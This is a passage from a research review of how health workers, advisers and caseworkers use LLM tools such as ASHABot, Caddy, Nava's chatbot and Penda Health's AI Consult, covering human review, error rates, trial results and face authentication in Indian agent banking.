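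In the CataractBot deployment, five doctors and two coordinators gave a verdict on 1,666 of 1,797 answers and left only about 1 per cent of medical questions unverified. CataractBot had far fewer experts per user than ASHABot, so a shortage of supervisors cannot fully explain why ASHABot's questions went unanswered in Salumbar. The CataractBot doctors had more training than ASHABot's 15 auxiliary nurse midwives and were answering questions about their own patients. Each CataractBot question also had a named person responsible for it, whereas any of the nurse midwives could leave a question to the others.

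The experts were less diligent when they gained nothing from a reply. They did not verify the bot's answers to a quarter of practical questions, such as when a patient should arrive for surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a reply meant for one patient could not go into the bot's documents, so it would not save the staff any work later.

One response to ANMs' gaps in knowledge is to give them an AI tool too. The Indian charity ARMMAN is introducing a chatbot to help ANMs care for women with high-risk pregnancies, according to its *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026). This could make ANMs more willing to answer, but it would not give ASHAs an independent check if it drew on the same guidelines as the ASHAs' chatbot.

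### The answers that no one had to check

ASHABot answered 1,348 clinical questions itself, and none of those answers went automatically to an ANM. Ramjee and colleagues do not report how many were wrong, but earlier tests give a rough idea. In the pilot, field staff marked 9 of 299 answers as wrong, not counting replies of "I don't know". Two doctors on the research team rated other samples of 63 and 100 answers, which averaged 94 and 85 per cent for accuracy.

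The table applies these results to the answers ASHAs received in the field. It is only a rough illustration, because it treats every point below a full score as a wrong answer.

| Basis | Share assumed wrong | Wrong answers out of 1,348 |
|---|---|---|
| Field staff, 299 pilot answers | 3% | About 40 |
| Doctor who rated 63 answers | 6% | About 85 |
| Doctor who rated 100 answers | 15% | About 200 |

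The doctors could give partial credit, so an average score is not the share of correct answers. The published averages and spreads match a three-point scale on which one doctor gave the lowest mark to 6 of 63 answers, and the other gave it to 5 of 100 and a middle mark to 35 more. If so, 5 to 10 per cent of the answers were clearly wrong, which would mean roughly 70 to 130 clearly wrong answers in the field.

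The true number of wrong answers could be lower, because the team improved the bot's documents after testing and the bot itself had suggested many of the field questions. Even the lowest estimate, 40 wrong answers, is twice the number of consensus replies the ANMs produced.

CataractBot gives a more direct measure of what ASHABot's forwarding rule would miss. Its experts rejected 319 answers. In 145 of these, the bot had said it did not know. The other 174 were actual answers, almost one in ten of everything the experts received, and nobody would have reviewed them under ASHABot's rule. Most were probably incomplete rather than false, since the experts usually corrected an answer by adding information, and some of their factual corrections reflected one doctor's preferences.

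ASHAs could still object to a wrong answer, but over time they became less likely to check. At first they asked the bot questions they could already answer. When it did well, they gradually stopped comparing its replies with their handbooks or asking ANMs. They also trusted the bot more because it sometimes replied that it didn't know, which they took as a sign that it would answer only when it was right. Its welcome messages named Rajasthan's health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA said that whatever the government says is correct. If the bot and an ANM disagreed, ASHAs were more inclined to believe the bot.

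Patients could also encounter this authority directly. Two women had refused the Antara injection because they feared it would make them infertile. An ASHA showed them the bot's answer that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. Seeing the answer gave them some chance to question it, but they had no independent way to check it.

### A vaccine mix-up and two disputes

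One ASHA was working in a crowd when she mixed up the vaccines for two babies, aged 2.5 and 3.5 months. She asked ASHABot what to do, and it replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month, so that both babies would still have them within six months. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have gone back to the children's homes "again and again" to make sure they were all right.

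The bot may have been right about the schedule, but a schedule cannot show whether a particular baby has become ill. On a visit, the ASHA could have looked at the children, and their mothers could have told her about a fever or swelling. Because the bot had an answer, it also did not alert an ANM to the mix-up.

The same ASHA said she asked the bot questions that she did not ask ANMs or doctors. The project did not show ASHAs' conversations to their supervisors, and without that privacy she might not have mentioned her mistake to anyone. If the bot had sent every question to her ANM, the ANM might have caught more errors in its answers, but ASHAs might have told it about fewer of their own mistakes. The bot could have passed on her case without her name, or told her to visit the babies anyway.

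Ramjee and colleagues recorded only two cases in which an ASHA disagreed with the bot, both involving the woman who had sent the most messages. In one, she believed patients should take iron tablets at night after food, but the bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She followed her training and asked her ANM, who agreed with her. In the other, the bot listed helping victims of violence among an ASHA's duties. She thought her role covered only health, and she did not ask anyone. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the bot was right both times.

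Two disputes are too few to estimate a rate, and ASHAs may have forgotten others or ignored bad advice without reporting it. Still, the bot probably gave dozens of wrong answers, and both recorded objections were to correct answers. In the iron dispute, the ASHA escalated her doubt as the trainers had asked, but the ANM wrongly agreed with her.

The workload alone would not have ruled out having ANMs approve every answer at this scale. Sending each of the 1,612 clinical questions to one ANM would have meant about 107 per ANM over the study, or one a day, far fewer than the 461 prompts each actually received. But a single ANM took 31 hours on average to reply, and she might have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

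ASHABot has since grown well beyond the study. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports totals of 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages. It also reports that nurses' answers to forwarded questions arrive "within hours", much faster than the 58.6 hours in the study. The team is exploring using additional LLMs to check quality, though different models often make the same mistakes.

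The bot is called Khushi Baby ASHA Saheli on WhatsApp, so it seems to be the chatbot that none of the ASHAs Sehgal and colleagues interviewed had used in the previous month.

### Caddy and approval in advance

Citizens Advice is a network of local charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Trainee advisers ask a supervisor about difficult cases over an internal chat, often while the client waits. The local charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built an AI tool called Caddy to speed this up, and later developed it with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI).

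Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process:

1. The adviser types the client's question into Caddy.
2. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it.
4. Caddy sends the approved answer to the adviser, who explains it to the client.

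A supervisor can therefore catch a confidently worded error before the adviser or client sees it. These supervisors were already answering such questions as part of their job, and Caddy replaced some of their searching and typing, whereas ASHABot gave ANMs an extra task.

Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. Supervisors passed on 80 per cent of the drafts unchanged. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's review, down from ten. *Caddy*, a summary of the project by i.AI and its partners, describes the evaluation as a randomised trial. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

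UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls and that the advisers themselves judged whether they had resolved the problem. A problem may also seem resolved when the client gets a clear but wrong answer. Confidence is no better a measure of accuracy, since it could rise just as much if Caddy made wrong answers sound convincing.

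The 80 per cent is an approval rate, although Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as Caddy's accuracy. Supervisors may have approved some drafts that were wrong, and some that they did not approve may only have needed clearer wording. The share of errors that they caught is therefore unknown. To estimate it, Citizens Advice could have a specialist re-examine a sample of approved answers. It could also add drafts with known mistakes to the supervisors' queue, and stop any that they approved from reaching an adviser.

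Stanford Justice Innovation's article, based on a talk by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, is the fullest account of the pilot. i.AI's publications list, *Insights*, includes full evaluations of two other tools, one for analysing public consultations and one for digitising planning records. As of June 2026, its only entry on Caddy was a blog post from March 2025.

### When review becomes a bottleneck

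Some advisers in the pilot complained about waiting for a supervisor in low-risk cases and wanted to approve those answers themselves. The team began exploring this for experienced advisers. It also hoped to build a bank of fully accurate answers that would need no further review, and perhaps to let clients use Caddy directly for basic questions.

Pearson defended the review when an audience member asked whether the money would be better spent on training staff. In *Building Caddy*, a record of the session by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, he calls the supervisor a "crucial safeguard". The review also has a regulatory purpose, because accredited organisations must stand behind the immigration advice they give. Even so, he said Citizens Advice planned to automate answers that were consistently correct.

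The correct answer to a question may differ from client to client. In the Los Angeles experiment, for example, the answer to a question about medical travel costs depended on the client's age and disability status. An adviser who leaves out such a fact could get an approved answer that does not apply to her client. A supervisor might ask about the missing fact, but a system that automatically matches her question to an earlier one could easily miss it. Vague questions were already a known cause of poor drafts in the pilot.

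Review of Caddy's answers may already have become less strict. In 2025, UKAuthority reported that Caddy still sent all generated content to a supervisor. i.AI's more recent *Building better frontline services* says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". More than 40 offices now use it, and over 70 are waiting. If the software decides when a check is needed, Caddy will have the same weakness as ASHABot. If the adviser decides, a confidently worded error will be checked only if she doubts it.

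Another way to reduce a supervisor's work is to give the AI only to the supervisor. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment that the digital agency dxw ran with England's Department for Education. A central team of specialists answers regional officers' questions about how to carry out policy. The specialists, not the officers, used an AI assistant that searched long guidance documents and linked to the relevant passages.

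The assistant helped specialists find the national rules but could not answer questions that depended on local circumstances. On some complex subjects, it handled even the national guidance too poorly to be of much use. dxw concludes that users of such a tool must be able to recognise inaccurate answers, which is easier to expect of specialists than of generalists.

This arrangement keeps unchecked AI output away from the person least able to judge it. But the officer still has to wait for the specialist, so the arrangement would be of little use to an ASHA whose ANM takes a day to reply.

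### Los Angeles, where the caseworker decides

Nava's benefits chatbot, which also featured in the Los Angeles experiment, lets the caseworker decide whether to check its answers. She chooses when to consult it and reads the answer while the client is on the phone or in the office. No step requires a supervisor's approval. According to Nava's *Assistive Chatbot*, the quotations with each answer are meant to let her verify it herself.

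In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was part of Benefit Navigator, a website that caseworkers already used to work out which benefits and tax credits a client could claim. About 65 per cent of caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time.

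Staff used the chatbot more at sites that handled many new clients quickly than at sites with long-term cases. The heaviest users worked where colleagues and managers encouraged them and staff took an active part in the training. Forty per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about recommending the chatbot, and the rest were less so.

Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists several reasons caseworkers gave for not using the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others preferred official websites or wanted details of local shelters and agencies, which the chatbot did not cover. Some feared passing on outdated rules and asked for every answer to show when it was last updated. The request was sensible because a quotation from an old rule looks the same as one from a current rule.

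Some caseworkers did not use the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer. This saves time when they are right, but a caseworker who is confidently wrong about a rule sees no reason to consult the chatbot or phone a colleague. If she does use the chatbot and its answer matches her mistaken belief, she will probably not check it.

The pilot provides little evidence on whether caseworkers caught the chatbot's mistakes. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average, but that figure comes from the experiment with hypothetical clients. Usage records also cannot show whether a caseworker who stopped using the chatbot had noticed errors or had forgotten about it.

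The pilot did not establish whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier, because few people completed the final survey. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, nevertheless presents lower learning costs as an established result. An operating organisation that read only the summary could overestimate the chatbot's benefits.

Clients would also find it hard to check the answers. The chatbot's replies required a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, above the eighth-grade level that Chen and colleagues cite as the recommended standard. If a caseworker reads a reply aloud word for word, the client may therefore be unable to tell whether it fits their situation. The caseworker can explain it in simpler words, but then the client depends on the caseworker having understood it correctly.

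### Checking conversations afterwards

Checking a sample of conversations adds no delay and can find errors that neither the AI nor the worker suspected. Suppose staff read a random 5 per cent of the logs. A mistake that occurs only once has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. If the same mistake occurs k times, the chance that the staff see it at least once is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that a reader sees a mistake at least once is 64 per cent if it occurs 20 times and over 99 per cent if it occurs 100 times. A reader would therefore probably find an outdated dose in the approved documents before long, if they recognised it as outdated. Staff could then correct the document for everyone and trace the patients who had already received the wrong dose, if the logs identified them.

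Projects often rely on this work without accounting for the labour it takes. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of an LLM chatbot for menstrual health, people reviewed conversation logs and refined the chatbot's documents throughout a short deployment. The study calls this labour "essential for safety and cultural alignment" but acknowledges that it limits how far the chatbot can expand. In Salumbar, researchers and Khushi Baby staff likewise monitored what 20 ASHAs asked and what the bot and ANMs answered, but doing the same for a million ASHAs would take many more readers.

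CataractBot's experts reviewed answers after patients had received them, but they tried to review them all. The share of answers they marked as accurate and complete rose from 66 per cent in the first four weeks to 85 per cent in the last four of the 24 weeks, as their corrections went into the documents. A verdict took 160 minutes on average. Once an expert had rejected an answer, writing the correction took less than two minutes, so almost all of the delay came before an expert looked at the question. A patient who asked whether to eat before surgery could have acted on the first answer before a correction arrived.

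Reviewers can also introduce errors or contradictions. One CataractBot doctor approved advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, while another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the documents, and the bot began giving different patients different answers. Sachdeva and colleagues propose storing each surgeon's preferences separately and showing reviewers what is already in the documents.

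A reviewer of ASHABot's logs could check whether its advice about the vaccine mix-up matched the vaccination schedule, but she could not tell from the conversation how the two babies were. Someone would have to visit them or phone their parents to find out.

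## Trials and safety reviews that follow the patient

Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. Calls like these, unlike a log of questions and answers, can show whether patients do better when the person treating them uses an LLM.

Penda's staff have advantages that village health workers lack. Its clinical officers hold a three-year diploma, may diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, and have a laboratory and pharmacy on site. They are still intermediaries, because the patient takes the medicine but never sees the AI's output.

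### AI Consult and the 2025 study

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is part of its electronic medical record. The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when the officer clicked a button. The second, from January 2025, runs in the background. Each time the officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and displays a colour:

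- Green means that the AI has found no problem.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. The officer must read and acknowledge the message before going on, but can leave her decision unchanged.

This AI tool checks the person using it, whereas most AI tools for health workers need a person to check them. It can therefore fail by raising a false alarm or by showing green when something is wrong.

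*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design that checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. To count errors, 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits it took to prevent one error.

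| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | about 57% | about 50% |

The physicians' ratings indicated that about half the visits still involved a treatment error when the clinician had AI Consult. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

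In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower than without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent. The share stayed at 40 per cent among the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display.

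An officer who relied on AI Consult's green tick alone would have missed many treatment errors. The physicians found such errors in 34 per cent of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68 per cent where it was red.

In the follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients.

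The calls also suggest that patients are poor judges of some errors. Among patients whose medicines the physicians considered inappropriate, 7.9 per cent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, patients who want an unnecessary antibiotic are unlikely to complain about receiving it.

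Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. One patient in each group died. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, including a prescription that was unsafe in early pregnancy, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice created a new danger.

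### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients much more closely. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with fewer than 1 per cent of them.

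The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two family physicians from a panel of six judged each possible failure without seeing the AI's output.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, so the raw odds ratio is

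(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

On this figure, patients did very slightly worse with the AI. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would blame the AI for a difference between clinics. An invented example with two clinics illustrates the effect:

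| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Patients at each clinic do better with the AI, but the AI group's combined rate is worse because most of the group attended the clinic with more failures. The adjusted ratio mainly compares patients within the same clinic, so it is the better guide, though it depends on the statistical model. The uneven spread of patients across clinics probably explains the reversal in the real trial.

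The adjusted result corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to 1 more. The physicians attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult. These events were too rare to show much about uncommon harms, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Why fewer errors on paper may not mean fewer failures

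The trial was too small to detect the benefit suggested by the 2025 study. About 20 in 1,000 patients without AI Consult had a treatment failure. If treatment errors caused all of these failures, and the AI prevented 13 per cent of them, in line with its effect on treatment errors, failures would fall by 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 per 1,000. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000.

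Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. A child with a viral cold will usually get better with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Other errors, such as overlooking high blood pressure, may do no visible harm for years. An AI that corrected both kinds of error would make care more accurate without changing what patients report after two weeks.

Physicians who read only the notes may also mistake a fuller description of care for better care. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. In the 2026 trial, reviewers likewise preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but the two groups prescribed antibiotics for fever correctly at similar rates.

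Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility by having doctors examine the same patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients. These workers have a three-year diploma that focuses on outreach and basic care. Each worker wrote a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient independently, so the workers' plans never affected anyone's treatment. The doctor later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

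Academic doctors who had not met the patients also judged the plans for 59 of them. The researchers chose these 59 because the on-site doctors had found serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | First plans with an error | Revised plans with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who had examined the patients | 450 | 64% | 63% |
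| The same doctors, selected patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 59 | 63% | 48% |

The academic doctors saw a clear improvement, while the on-site doctors, who had met the patients, saw almost none. Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The on-site doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep up the treatment. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell which group was right, but their result is a reason to be cautious about any study that judges care from written text alone, including the Lagos comparison by Munnee and colleagues.

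The effect on laboratory tests was also mixed. After the LLM's comments, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, nearly all of which were negative. In one case the LLM's advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before treating the patient. In response, the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The drug was right, because the patient did have malaria, but the advice to test first was sound.

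### Harmful advice and what clinicians did with it

The Kano study also measured whether workers could tell good advice from bad. The LLM made nearly four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53 per cent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35 per cent would have taken it further away. Workers followed about 37 per cent of the first kind and 34 per cent of the second. If the doctor's plan is the standard, their calibrated trust was only about 4 points, compared with 26 for the ASHAs on clear questions in Rajasthan. The figure is approximate because the doctors will sometimes have been wrong and a second AI sorted the recommendations.

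The workers noticed more errors than they reported. They flagged an LLM error in only 0.5 per cent of consultations, but in the final survey 10 of 18 agreed that the LLM had made errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them. An organisation that relied on such reports would have concluded that the LLM hardly ever made errors.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review in Nairobi of the first version of AI Consult, which had the button. Penda recruited 30 physicians, who had half a day of training and practised on 30 records. They examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. For each one, they compared the officer's original notes, the AI's advice and the final notes, and recorded whether the advice was actively harmful and whether it appeared in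 the final notes.

They judged 115 pieces of advice (7.8 per cent) harmful, 37 of them seriously harmful. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine, followed by failure to mention an important alternative diagnosis. Invented or inaccurate content appeared in 3.4 per cent of answers, often because the AI misread local shorthand. For example, it took "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

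Harmful advice appeared fully or partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58 per cent). The officers reduced or removed a risk in their own notes in only 22 per cent of the cases where the reviewers had found one. Taken at face value, these figures would give a calibrated trust of −36 points.

That comparison is probably too harsh on the officers. When the researchers re-examined the advice rated as seriously harmful, they found that much of it reflected debatable judgements. In most cases the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, but had to revise her notes to follow good advice. Officers made no changes prompted by the AI in 62 per cent of consultations, so inertia alone would produce part of the gap. Even so, an AI that endorses a mistake makes the officer less likely to reconsider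 it.

In absolute terms, the officers still acted on good advice more often than bad, reducing a risk in 118 consultations and adopting harmful advice in 67. In another 362, the AI gave helpful guidance about a risk but the officer did not follow it. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient.

The 2026 trial found a similar reluctance with the second version. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The panel thought 72 per cent of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, most of these must have been failures to take good advice fully. Underreliance may be another reason the tool had no clear effect on patients, particularly as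 the trial offered no extra incentives to use it.

### Studies of less trained workers

Researchers have not yet published a trial that follows patients whose village health worker uses an LLM. The nearest evidence from Rwanda is about the quality of written answers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers had recorded in Kinyarwanda. Five LLMs answered them, as did local general practitioners and nurses. Clinicians then scored the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria.

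In English, all five LLMs outscored the local clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged 4.56, which was 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron, a medical LLM, produced unusable answers, while the other four scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English and still outscored the clinicians. An LLM's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with US$5.43 for a general practitioner's, though consulting fees probably inflated the general practitioners' figure.

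The clinicians trailed the LLMs most on including important information. They had written short replies, and the scorers seemed to prefer the LLMs' longer, more structured ones. But a health worker in a patient's home may well find a shorter answer easier to use.

The LLMs also received unusually good questions. A one-day workshop had taught the workers how to describe a case fully. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for problems such as missing information or poor sound, and linguists corrected the transcripts and translations. In ordinary use, the AI would have received the rejected recordings too. ASHABot's mistranslations in Rajasthan suggest that this preparation removed much of the difficulty.

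*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a second Rwandan study, which would record 800 real consultations by 100 community health workers in two districts. Software transcribes and translates each recording, and the researchers remove the worker's own decision. An LLM then decides whether to refer the patient to a health centre, but its output plays no part in the patient's care. Panels of three general practitioners judge the worker's decision and the LLM's, first from the transcript alone and then with information about how the patient fared over the next 5 or 14 days.

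This design gives the LLM the patient's own words as well as the worker's, so it may pick up a symptom that the worker ignored. The second judgement can also reveal errors that looked reasonable at the time. But the study cannot show whether a worker would follow the LLM's advice. It began in July 2025, and its results were due later that year but do not appear to have been published yet.

Nigeria's Community Health Extension Worker Assistant, or CHEWA, is for health workers without a smartphone or internet connection. They call a free number from an ordinary phone, ask a question aloud and hear an LLM's answer. The global health charity PATH and its partners began a study of the hotline in June 2025. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (PATH, 2025) describes the study, which involves 100 workers and about 3,000 patient encounters. Its results do not seem to be public either.

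PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites earlier research in which Nigerian workers did well when they could phone a doctor, and proposes the AI as a substitute that works even when no doctor is available. In the study, however, experts read the transcripts within an hour and phone the worker if an answer was unsafe, and the worker then has to reach the patient and correct the treatment. This is a sensible precaution, and few other designs cover every step from finding an error to correcting the patient's treatment. But good results would only be evidence for using the AI with expert review, and a cheaper service without that review might be less safe.

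### The Lesotho trial, with fixed rules instead of an LLM

A trial in rural Lesotho found that workers with very little training can treat patients successfully with the right software. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) covers 547 adults with high blood pressure in 97 villages. In about half the villages, a local health worker prescribed blood-pressure pills and adjusted the dose with help from a tablet app. She had trained for a week in diagnosis and data collection and for two more days in treatment. In the other villages, the worker referred patients to a clinic.

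After a year, 58 per cent of patients in the first group had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48 per cent in the second. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.29. Three patients died in the first group and six in the second.

The app does not appear to use AI. Gerber and colleagues describe a fixed set of rules from Lesotho's national treatment guidelines, which they programmed with an open-source toolkit for community health. The trial therefore does not show that an LLM would work. Nor does it isolate the effect of the app, because patients in the first group could also get pills in their own village. Among those not already on treatment, 86 per cent had started within six months, compared with 29 per cent of those who had to go to a clinic. The workers who gave the treatment also measured the results, which could have introduced some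 bias, although the app calculated the averages.

The trial is still a useful comparison because the app told the worker to refer any patient whose blood pressure stayed too high on the strongest dose, or who had side effects or warning signs. Nine patients on the pills had swollen ankles, which went away when they changed medicine. A blood pressure reading could trigger a referral, so the worker did not have to suspect a mistake. An LLM that answers questions about any illness usually has no such measurement to check its advice against.

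### From clinical officers to village workers

Some lessons from Nairobi probably apply in villages too. A warning that comes after the worker has explained the treatment will be awkward to act on anywhere, and workers may need coaching before they act on warnings at all. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma adopted more than half of the harmful advice, so workers with a few weeks of training are unlikely to reject more of it.

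The size of any benefit is harder to predict. A village worker knows less medicine than a clinical officer, so good advice could improve her decisions more, as it did for caseworkers on hard questions in Los Angeles. But much of AI Consult's advice concerned tests and medicines she cannot order. Her most important decision is often whether to send someone to a clinic, and the Rwandan recordings should help to assess that decision.

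Village workers may also lack anyone to check the AI. In nearly all of these studies, outside experts found the errors by reading notes, judging alerts or examining the patient again. The findings can depend heavily on which experts are chosen. Before the safety review, Penda's own quality team had audited 100 random cases from early use of the first version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8 per cent of the advice had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases it could assess would have been about 1 in 3,000. The team and the safety reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of advice.

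Expert checking is expensive on a national scale. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost more than US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their own evaluators. Checking a random 5 per cent would cost about US$700,000.

It costs less to ask patients how they are, and some services already do this. Rwanda's community health workers normally follow up with patients on the fifth day. If a patient is no better, that can prompt a second look at the advice, even if neither she nor the worker knows it was wrong.

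## Case reports from agent banking, welfare offices and farm advice

No one appears to have followed the customers of bank agents, or people who claim welfare through a clerk, the way Penda Health followed its patients. Most evidence about AI in these settings comes from payment statistics, court orders and journalism. A good case report can show how a woman lost her food ration and who could have prevented it, but not how often this happens, because reporters look for people who were harmed, and those people can describe only the errors they noticed.

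### How agent banking works

A bank agent is typically a shopkeeper who takes deposits and pays out cash for a bank in return for commission. India's agents use the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs. The customer gives her bank's name and her Aadhaar number, and the agent scans her finger, eye or face with a phone or small terminal. If the scan matches her Aadhaar record and her bank approves the payment, the agent hands her cash from his till.

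Customers made between 550 and 630 million AePS withdrawals in each half-year from 2022 to mid-2026, according to central bank figures in IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026). The average withdrawal was between 2,300 and 3,100 rupees. Many customers need this money for food, so a refused withdrawal matters even if they get the cash a week later.

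Customers often use another bank's agent. The Indian School of Business reports that they did so in 51.9 per cent of AePS transactions in 2022–23. When one of these payments fails, neither bank sees the whole problem, because the agent answers to one and the customer's account is with the other.

### AI at the counter

Face matching is the clearest use of current AI at agents' counters. Outlook Business' *Airtel Payments Bank Partners NPCI To Roll Out Face Authentication For AePS* reports that Airtel Payments Bank was among the first four banks to offer it for AePS, at 500,000 banking points. NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of 39th AePS Steering Committee Meeting* (2025) record that several banks had enabled it by July 2025 and that NPCI urged the others to finish soon. Sharma (2025), in *Women lead the charge in AePS face authentication for cash withdrawals*, reports that 40 per cent of women used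 it for withdrawals, based on a survey by PayNearby, a company that runs an agent network.

By May 2026 NPCI had stopped face matching for withdrawals. *NPCI Discontinued Face Authentication for AePS* (Maniyar, 2026) reports that fraudsters had emptied accounts by holding a photograph or video of the owner up to the camera. Customers can still use their faces to check a balance or deposit cash. Maniyar writes for Mantra, which sells the fingerprint and iris scanners that agents now need, so the company has an interest in the change.

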